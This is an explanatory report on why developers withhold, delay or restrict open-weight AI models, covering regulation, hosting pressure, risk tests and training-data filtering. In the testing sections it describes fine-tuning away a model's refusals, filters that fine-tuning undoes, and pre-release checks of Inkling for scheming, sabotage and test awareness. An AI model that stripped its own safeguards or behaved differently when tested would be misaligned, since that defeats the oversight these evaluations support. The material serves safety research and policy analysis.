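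Several people had already downloaded the weights, and they posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The team's permissive licence allowed this. OctoAI, a company that sold access to open models, kept WizardLM-2 running and had Vijil, an evaluation company, test it for toxicity.

In Vijil's test, WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than Mixtral-8x22B, the public model that Microsoft's team had built it on. WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of 1,000 prompts meant to provoke insults, against 75.6% for Mixtral, and 97.4% on severe toxicity, against 79.8%. It did slightly worse on a set of 50 adversarial attacks, passing 96% while Mixtral passed all of them. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the differences are large.

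Microsoft could not have known these results when it deleted the model, and a company has reason to enforce a required test even if the model later turns out to be harmless. Still, it withdrew the model because a test was missing, not because anyone had found a problem. Some users suspected that Microsoft wanted to protect the paid models of its partner OpenAI, because the team had boasted that the model nearly matched GPT-4. They offered no evidence, and the team's apology explains the haste better.

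Concern about harm is a more plausible motive for Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice-TTS in 2025, because the company cited actual misuse, though it did not describe it. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and Microsoft warns that people could use such speech for impersonation and fraud.

Users have put copies of the model back online, including a larger version. One community edition now lets users adapt the model to a new voice, which would be useful for impersonation. Microsoft still hosts the smaller model on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page, though it lists the online demonstration as disabled. The company withheld the code for running a model whose weights anyone could download, as it had with DialoGPT six years earlier.

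### Pressure through hosts and payment firms

A hosting company that fears scandal may restrict a model even when its developer does not. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about AI, published the weights of GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had made the model by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and had let it post thousands of messages there. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads after other researchers objected, but people who already had the weights kept sharing them elsewhere.

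Payment firms can also put pressure on the sites that host models. Civitai is the most popular site for sharing image and video models that users have adapted for sexual content. In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography.

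A payment firm earns little from any single site but could share the blame for what the site hosts, so it has reason to be more cautious than the site. Its pressure also affects thousands of models at once, without anyone having to persuade their makers. But users organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, yet it left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Kamachee and colleagues do not estimate how many of Civitai's users followed the models to Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much abuse the ban prevented rather than moved elsewhere.

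### What developers of open video models disclose

If fear of scandal reliably made developers cautious, those who make video generators should be among the most careful, because people use these models to make sexual videos of others without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. In a study of such abuse first published in December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues looked for precautions in the technical reports and licences of ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face.

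| Precaution against sexual misuse | Models, out of ten | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 2 | One sentence about Alibaba's Wan; an email about CogVideoX that did not describe the method |
| Suppressing the ability after training, or making it hard to restore | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing for the ability | 2 | A passage on tests of Cosmos; an email about CogVideoX, again without details |
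| Staged release | 0 | Nothing |
| A licence term against intimate images made without consent | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

The most common precaution was a licence term, which users can ignore. No developer reported testing what its model could do after users fine-tuned it for abuse, although fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, or described it in languages other than English. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

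Kamachee and colleagues also estimated which models people use for sexual content. On three Reddit forums for such content, Wan accounted for 40% of the search results for the ten models, compared with 16% on three general forums. Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% on the sexual-content forums and 24% on the general ones. These figures cover all sexual content, which they treat as a rough guide to the non-consensual kind. Wan's popularity on the sexual-content forums suggests that any filtering Alibaba did was not a strong safeguard.

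Kamachee and colleagues suggest that one reason developers stay silent is that disclosure invites scrutiny. A developer who describes a risk and an imperfect remedy is easier to criticise than one who publishes nothing, because critics can quote the description. Fear of scandal can therefore lead developers to disclose less without taking more care.

Another likely reason is that people can't easily tell which developer's model was used for the abuse. A user typically gets a modified version of the model from a third party, and the video doesn't carry the developer's name. Gemma's false answer, by contrast, came from a Google model that anyone could try on a Google website. This may be why Google acted within hours over false statements about a senator, while most developers of video models have said almost nothing about a much larger harm.

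### Do the cuts make a difference?

Critics can fairly call many of these cuts cosmetic, since users undid most of them within weeks. Mostaque answered complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 by pointing out that users could restore sexual content by fine-tuning the model. A related objection, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that one company's precautions achieve little once another has released a similar model without them.

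Kamachee and colleagues reply that defaults still matter, because many people will not make the effort to get round them. A substantial share of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, often with little technical skill. The researchers compare the problem to online piracy, where determined users can always find a free copy. One study they cite concluded that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They also argue that early releases shape what users expect and what later developers build, so a careless release can lead to harm beyond what people do with that model.

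The comparison with piracy supports restrictions by hosts better than cuts by a single developer. Most people find what they are looking for through search engines, and large hosting sites hold a similar position, but one developer among many does not. After Chern and colleagues published Anole, a casual user who wanted images from Chameleon only had to hear of the new model and be able to run it. That is still an obstacle for what Commey calls opportunistic adversaries, but a much smaller one than doing the original work.

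The best evidence that cuts to a model can last comes from Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images using three terms and found 128 results for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1 and 300,000 for SDXL. They also found 186 adapted models based on version 2 that users had tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 for version 1 and 19,015 for SDXL. They conclude that filtering training data is strongly associated with less sexual use, but note that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

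However, much of this difference reflects how few people used version 2 for anything. Version 2 had 20 sexual adapted models for every 100 others, compared with 49 for version 1. That ratio fell by a little more than half, but the figures imply that the number of non-sexual models was about 80 times smaller, at about 930 for version 2 against roughly 76,000 for version 1.

The filter may have led some people to avoid version 2, since users complained that it was useless for sexual content. Instead of putting the content back, they could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5, published a month before version 2.0. The figures are therefore evidence that Stability AI made version 2 a poor tool for sexual images, including abusive ones, but not that people made fewer such images overall.

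## When does expected regulation lead developers to withhold?

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful acts because a rule is unclear or may soon tighten. They use the term mostly for free speech, such as when a newspaper drops a true story rather than risk a libel trial. Developers of open models can face a similar choice. Publishing weights is usually legal, but a developer may not know whether a regulator will object to the training data or whether a legislature will hold it responsible for what users do with the model.

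Even a small chance of a penalty can stop a release if the penalty is large relative to the benefit. Suppose a release is worth B to a developer, who expects a penalty of C with probability p. Publishing is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × C. Unclear law raises p even for releases that a court would eventually allow. B is often modest, because much of the benefit of open weights goes to people who pay nothing for them. A developer also cannot make published weights comply with a later rule. Expected regulation can instead prompt earlier releases, because a developer who foresees a ban on future releases has a reason to publish now.

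A law in force can compel a developer to withhold a model, but an expected law cannot. A law in force can also deter releases that it permits if its meaning is unclear. Officials sometimes press a developer to withhold a model when no law requires it, and the developer may comply in the hope of avoiding a law.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is an early case of official pressure without a law. When Stability AI released the image generator's weights on 22 August 2022, it relied on a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a filter for sexual images to limit misuse. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these were not a substantial barrier. Users could easily switch off the filter, and the beta testers reportedly had not checked whether the model would make sexual images of real people. In September, a new technique called DreamBooth let users adapt such a model to a particular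 subject with three to five pictures.

On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, called on the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict open image generators. She wrote that people were using Stable Diffusion to make pornography, some of it depicting real people, and pictures of violently beaten Asian women. In her view, Stability AI knew or should have known that this would happen. She urged the government to consider export controls, which limit transfers of sensitive technology abroad, and asked what further powers it might need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticised her call for restrictions.

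Eshoo could not order Stability AI to delay a release, but the company still held back version 1.5, a further-trained checkpoint that users had been expecting for weeks. In a public post that October, Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote that the company had slowed down after hearing from regulators and the public that it should do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. He also warned that open-source AI might not survive if developers ignored reasonable concerns. On this account, Stability AI delayed a lawful release partly to make a future ban less likely.

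Runway, a start-up that had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 itself. Its download page on Hugging Face, *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022), dates from 20 October, four weeks after Eshoo's letter. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, marked the page as disputed and invited both companies to respond in public. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request. One commenter argued that Stability AI had no case because the licence for earlier versions let anyone distribute models derived from them.

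The takedown request complicates Jeffries's explanation, because a company would want the file removed whether it feared regulation or hoped to profit from controlling the file. Stability AI's next steps fit both motives. It filtered version 2.0, which annoyed users and so is hard to explain commercially. It also gained more control over later releases. In a later policy submission, Stability AI dates its "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion to late 2022, starting with version 2.0.

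Fear of scandal and fear of regulation are also hard to separate here, because Eshoo was complaining about images that had already caused a scandal. She sent a second letter on 18 October, about AI and biological risks, which again cited Stable Diffusion. But according to DataGuidance she announced it only on 25 October, after Runway's release, so it probably played no part in the delay.

### Models withheld from one region

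The clearest evidence of the law's influence comes from models that a developer offers in one place and withholds in another. The same weights are equally dangerous and finished in both places, so the main differences are the law and how officials apply it.

In July 2024 Meta told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, video and audio as well as text, but not in the European Union. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its concern was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018, rather than the new AI Act. Meta also named the GDPR in an AFP report carried by Space War.

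Meta wanted to train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It said it had briefed EU regulators months ahead and sent users more than 2 billion notices with a way to opt out. But in June regulators told it to pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later sent it dozens of questions. Meta was reacting to a law that was already in force, though it was still unsettled how that law applied to AI training.

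The United Kingdom's data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, but Meta planned to release the model there and said that it did not see the same uncertainty. The wording of the law therefore cannot explain the difference, but the conduct of regulators can. Bargaining can also explain it, because Meta was in a dispute with EU regulators over training data, and withholding a popular free model gave European companies a reason to take its side.

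The terms that Meta eventually adopted are narrower than a ban on use in Europe. For Llama 4, Meta grants no rights in multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how this works in practice:

- A company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and sell it to Europeans.
- It may use developers in its own EU office to do the work.
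- A separate European affiliate may not take part in development or distribution.
- A person living in the EU may use the models at work for a foreign employer, but not for their own projects.

These terms look more like an attempt to limit Meta's own legal exposure than protection against a dangerous model, since Europeans can still use products that contain the model. The FAQ gives no reason for the terms, however. The restriction still applies to Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Meta has since moved away from open release, so it may see little point in revising old licences.

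Tencent's exclusion of the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea is harder to explain. Tencent applied it to HunyuanVideo on 3 December 2024. Tencent (2025) then repeated it in the licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, without citing any law. This licence is stricter than Meta's because it also forbids using or displaying the model's outputs in the excluded places.

The exclusion can also discourage users. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for people who make AI images and videos, Arunderan, a user in the EU, asked whether posting videos made with HunyuanVideo on YouTube was allowed. Arunderan had heard a rumour that someone had already taken one down over the licence.

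AI legislation may have been Tencent's reason, since Tencent Cloud tells customers in the terms for its hosted AI services to comply with the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. But the United Kingdom, which Tencent also excluded, has no comparable law. South Korea's parliament passed its act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after Tencent had excluded the country, so if AI legislation was the reason, Tencent was responding there to a law it expected. Other possible reasons are data protection law, which all three places have, and general caution about claims over copyright or imitated faces.

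*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, 11% of the releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the United Kingdom. These add up to 68 cases, apparently counting a release twice if it was late or missing in both places.

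The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and factors such as limited computing or language support in nine. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially where developers trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

These figures combine open and closed models, so they do not measure how often open developers withhold for legal reasons. Meta, the main open developer of the four, had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the United Kingdom. GovAI had to judge causes from public sources, and companies that dislike a law have an interest in blaming it.

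Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either place. This may be because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If so, it is good evidence that unclear rules had earlier deterred releases, since withholding fell once the rules were clearer, even if they were no more lenient. But the companies had also become more commercial and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

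### What the EU AI Act asks of open models

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that companies blame the AI Act as well as data protection law for delays. The Act does not prohibit open weights, and it gives their developers a limited exemption. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024), developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not draw up technical documentation or supply information to companies that build the model into their own systems. They still have other duties, including adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

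The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with adversarial methods), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

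Meta nevertheless offered this text-only model in the EU in July 2024, as it had told Axios it would. It then withheld Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which had at most 90 billion parameters. If the AI Act had been Meta's main worry, it would have had more reason to withhold the larger text-only model. But the Act's duties were still a year away, so the comparison is better evidence of Meta's worries in 2024 than of how the Act affects releases now.

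The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open models are hard to monitor once released, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

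GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or prevented a release, but its data cover only ten months of the new duties and no enforcement of them. The Act could still lead some developers to exclude the EU in their licences so they can argue that they never offered the model there and have no duties under the Act.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that many opponents expected to discourage open release. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

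Opponents predicted that developers would stop publishing the weights of their largest models rather than risk liability for other people's modifications, which they could not control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would also make people hesitate to build on open models, for fear of losing access to them later.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to the governor to oppose SB 1047. One of them, Eshoo, also joined a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She had suggested export controls on open models two years earlier, so the bill's opponents included at least one person who thought open release could be harmful.

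Supporters replied that the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banking system. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, also amended it so that the duty to shut down a model covered only copies the developer controlled. This answered the objection that developers would be unable to comply, but it was still somewhat unclear what counted as reasonable care before publishing weights.

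Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its opponents' prediction was never tested. Developers' behaviour while the bill was pending does not show whether the prediction was right either. Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model during that time, but trained it with less than half the computing that would have brought the model under the bill.

Federal policy was also unsettled. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by the lawyers Meyer and Tsang, describes a recommendation from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on technology policy. The agency wanted the government to gather more evidence before regulating open models, but did not rule out restricting some of them. A developer planning a very large open model that summer could not have known which rules would apply when the model was ready.

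### The US order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government compelled Anthropic to withdraw models, although these were closed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without strict biological and cybersecurity safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company announced the restriction on 12 June.

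The government ordered that foreign nationals have no access to either model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The government lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted organisations in the United States.

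The order's wording did not require Anthropic to cut off American users, but Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. Anthropic was legally compelled to act, and it could do so because it hosted the models. A developer that had already published the weights could not have obeyed. An American company with an open model of similar ability therefore has reason to fear an order before release, or penalties after it. GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

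It is unclear whether the order has led any open developer to hold back a model. On 17 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it said came close to Fable's performance. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) mentions the US order as background but does not quote anyone at Moonshot citing it. In any case, Moonshot is a poor test of whether the order deters American companies from releasing models, because it answers mainly to the Chinese government.

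### Export controls and registration in China

Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that China's Commerce Ministry led meetings in June and early July 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of them said the limits might cover both closed and more open models, and might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. They had not decided whether or when any restrictions would take effect.

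Two of the same people said that Chinese authorities were worried about Mythos because it could exploit software flaws and because Washington might use it against China. Chinese legal experts had already discussed stricter rules for open models in May. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed a simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Under the proposal, developers would have to keep the most sensitive models from the public or limit them to domestic use.

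The draft that followed in October was milder towards open developers. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models, AI agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, as saying that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without an export licence. According to the account, transferring the technology itself would fall under the controls, but open-source releases would get a licence automatically.

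On 22 October the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews calls this an approval but does not identify a rule that required them to register. Foreigners had already been downloading DeepSeek's models for years, so registration can't have been a general condition of release before then.

| Measure in China | Status | Effect on open releases |
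|---|---|---|
| Rules for generative AI services, 2023 | In force | Compulsory, but mainly about content, intellectual property and users' rights |
| Commerce Ministry talks, June and July 2026 | Discussion | Possible pressure, but no legal duty |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 15 November | No duty while a draft; automatic licences proposed |
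| Registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax, October 2026 | Complete | Permits release; unclear whether the companies had to register |

An automatic licence would still let developers publish weights, but it would give the government a step in each release that officials could later make slower or conditional. A cautious company might prepare for that by reviewing weights separately from hosted services. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 requires this separate review, although the policy may have other causes.

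The Commerce Ministry's talks with Z.ai may also explain why the company delayed GLM-5.3 in August. Officials could have asked for the delay, or Z.ai could have hoped that visible caution would make them less likely to impose limits. The only evidence for either is the timing, and Z.ai gave a different reason. A secret prohibition is unlikely because Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. Officials could still have applied milder pressure, or Z.ai could have wanted to release the weights before any new rules took effect.

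## What do developers test before they publish weights?

Regulators have mostly let developers of open models decide how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back. Even the EU's AI Act, which requires tests of the largest models, sets no score at which a developer must keep the weights private. Most developers who explain their decisions compare the new model with what people can already get. For example, a model may be able to explain how a virus spreads, but people can already learn that from a textbook.

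### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this comparison its standard form. If H₁ is the harm to expect with the release and H₀ the harm to expect without it, the marginal risk is H₁ − H₀. They break the estimate into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk exists without open models.
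3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk can differ greatly from one threat to another. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent, because open image generators let people with little skill depict a specific person. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

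The finding about software flaws is out of date. It was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but open models have improved greatly since. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

A more lasting weakness of the test is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any model that scores at most three points above the best open model on some dangerous skill. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, even though each release passed. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework also does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and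 cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Why refusals don't count

A developer that hosts its model can test it as customers will use it, with refusals and filters in place. That test doesn't measure the risk of releasing open weights, because users can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier developers of open models still estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

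OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that testing only the released version of a model can understate what a modified version could do. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Developers therefore need to know what a capable attacker could do with the weights, and they estimate this with an adversarial fine-tuning test. They train their own model to stop refusing harmful requests, and sometimes to become better at dangerous tasks, and then measure its dangerous abilities. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so ordinary tests understate the danger most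 for the biggest models.

### Two delays and a fine-tuning study at OpenAI

In spring 2025 OpenAI said it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and planned to release it by the end of June. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* attributes the delay to unexpected progress by the research team. Altman did not say what the progress was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. This first delay looks like ordinary lateness, since the company wanted to improve the model and did not mention safety.

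Altman postponed the model again on 11 July, a week before the new date, and this time cited safety. He wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes both statements.

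Some people guessed instead that OpenAI had delayed its model because it feared comparison with Kimi K2, a strong open model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released on the day of Altman's announcement. Yuchen Jin, a poster on X, had heard that OpenAI discovered a big problem with its model just before release. Gizmodo (2025) found no confirmation that Kimi K2 had caused the delay.

The study OpenAI later published gives some support to its stated reason for the delay. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, which came out on 11 July, so OpenAI must have run at least that part of the safety testing after that date. But SecureBio, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on a separate set of biology tests, had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 came out. Much of the work was therefore complete when Altman announced the delay, and a technical fault could also have contributed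 to it.

Wallace and colleagues studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

The researchers compared the worst-case results for gpt-oss with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If gpt-oss at its worst was no more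 capable than o3, it should also fall below that level.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above experts but below o3; no clear difference from the open models |
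| Explaining failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Not stated in the main results | Below o3; clearly above the open models |

On SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model still scored below o3 on every set of hacking puzzles. In simulated networks, where a model must chain several steps into an attack, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

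Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. The company published the weights on 5 August 2025, about three and a half weeks after the second postponement.

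The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way. The comparison with the High threshold is less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with more training data or better tools might get further than OpenAI did. There was also little room for error, since o3 was already close to High, as noted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods. o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so the comparison with High depended heavily on the fourth, which tested whether a model could find errors in protocols.

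### The Inkling assessment

In 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines used a similar argument to justify publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests.

The company's own evaluations covered Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and a broad range of other misuse. They included harmful requests in 17 languages, as text, images and audio, alongside harmless requests that resembled them. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

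Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations access before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous skills related to weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested. According to Thinking Machines, none of the four found that the models posed meaningfully more real-world risk than existing open models or, where safeguards were assessed, had meaningfully weaker safeguards.

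Finally, Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The variants gave no help beyond what comparable open models could give. The company concluded that publishing the weights was "not likely to add material risk".

As described, Thinking Machines' test is less demanding than OpenAI's. The company describes training its variants to comply, but not training them to excel at dangerous tasks. The difference may not matter much in cybersecurity, where extra training barely helped gpt-oss, but it could matter more in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting it use a web browser. A test of compliance alone would measure only the effect of removing refusals.

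Thinking Machines also published no scores, so outsiders cannot see how close the comparisons were. Its conclusion is plausible mainly because Inkling, as the company acknowledges, was not at the frontier. The company expects to need a different approach as its models get stronger, and it has not yet decided what evidence should stop a release.

### Filtering the training data

A developer may not have to choose between publishing a dangerous model and withholding it if the model never learns the dangerous material. Thinking Machines considers this approach most promising in biology, where much of the knowledge depends on particular experimental findings that a model learns from specific documents. Stability AI had earlier tried something similar with sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

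In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training collection and 9.36% of a smaller collection used in the last phase. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the last phase and restored the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that collection to 4.96%. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

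O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they used one set of questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and another that the models had to answer without seeing the options side by side. On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably suffer.

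O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtering would survive tampering by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas defences added after training had failed within several hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. But O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find good training data harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless collection used in the test, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

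Later work suggests developers could strengthen the method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with actively suppressing medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model. To restore the model's performance, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that biologists use to study proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at modelling viral proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

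Filtering fails when a user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Another defence, applied after training, made models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They note that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help.

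Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the main difficulty, and cites experiments in which filtering failed when developers identified only half of the harmful samples. Removing whole documents discards useful text too, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for behaviour such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

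OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that filtering training data doesn't always make a model less capable in the filtered subject. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Half the text may be enough for a model to learn a subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost all the text on theirs.

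Hacking skills are even harder to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Filtering would not have helped with GLM-5.3 because, Axios reported, the model was deliberately trained in hacking. Filtering also cannot fix a model that has already been trained, so if a finished model fails a test, the developer must retrain it, restrict it or accept the risk.

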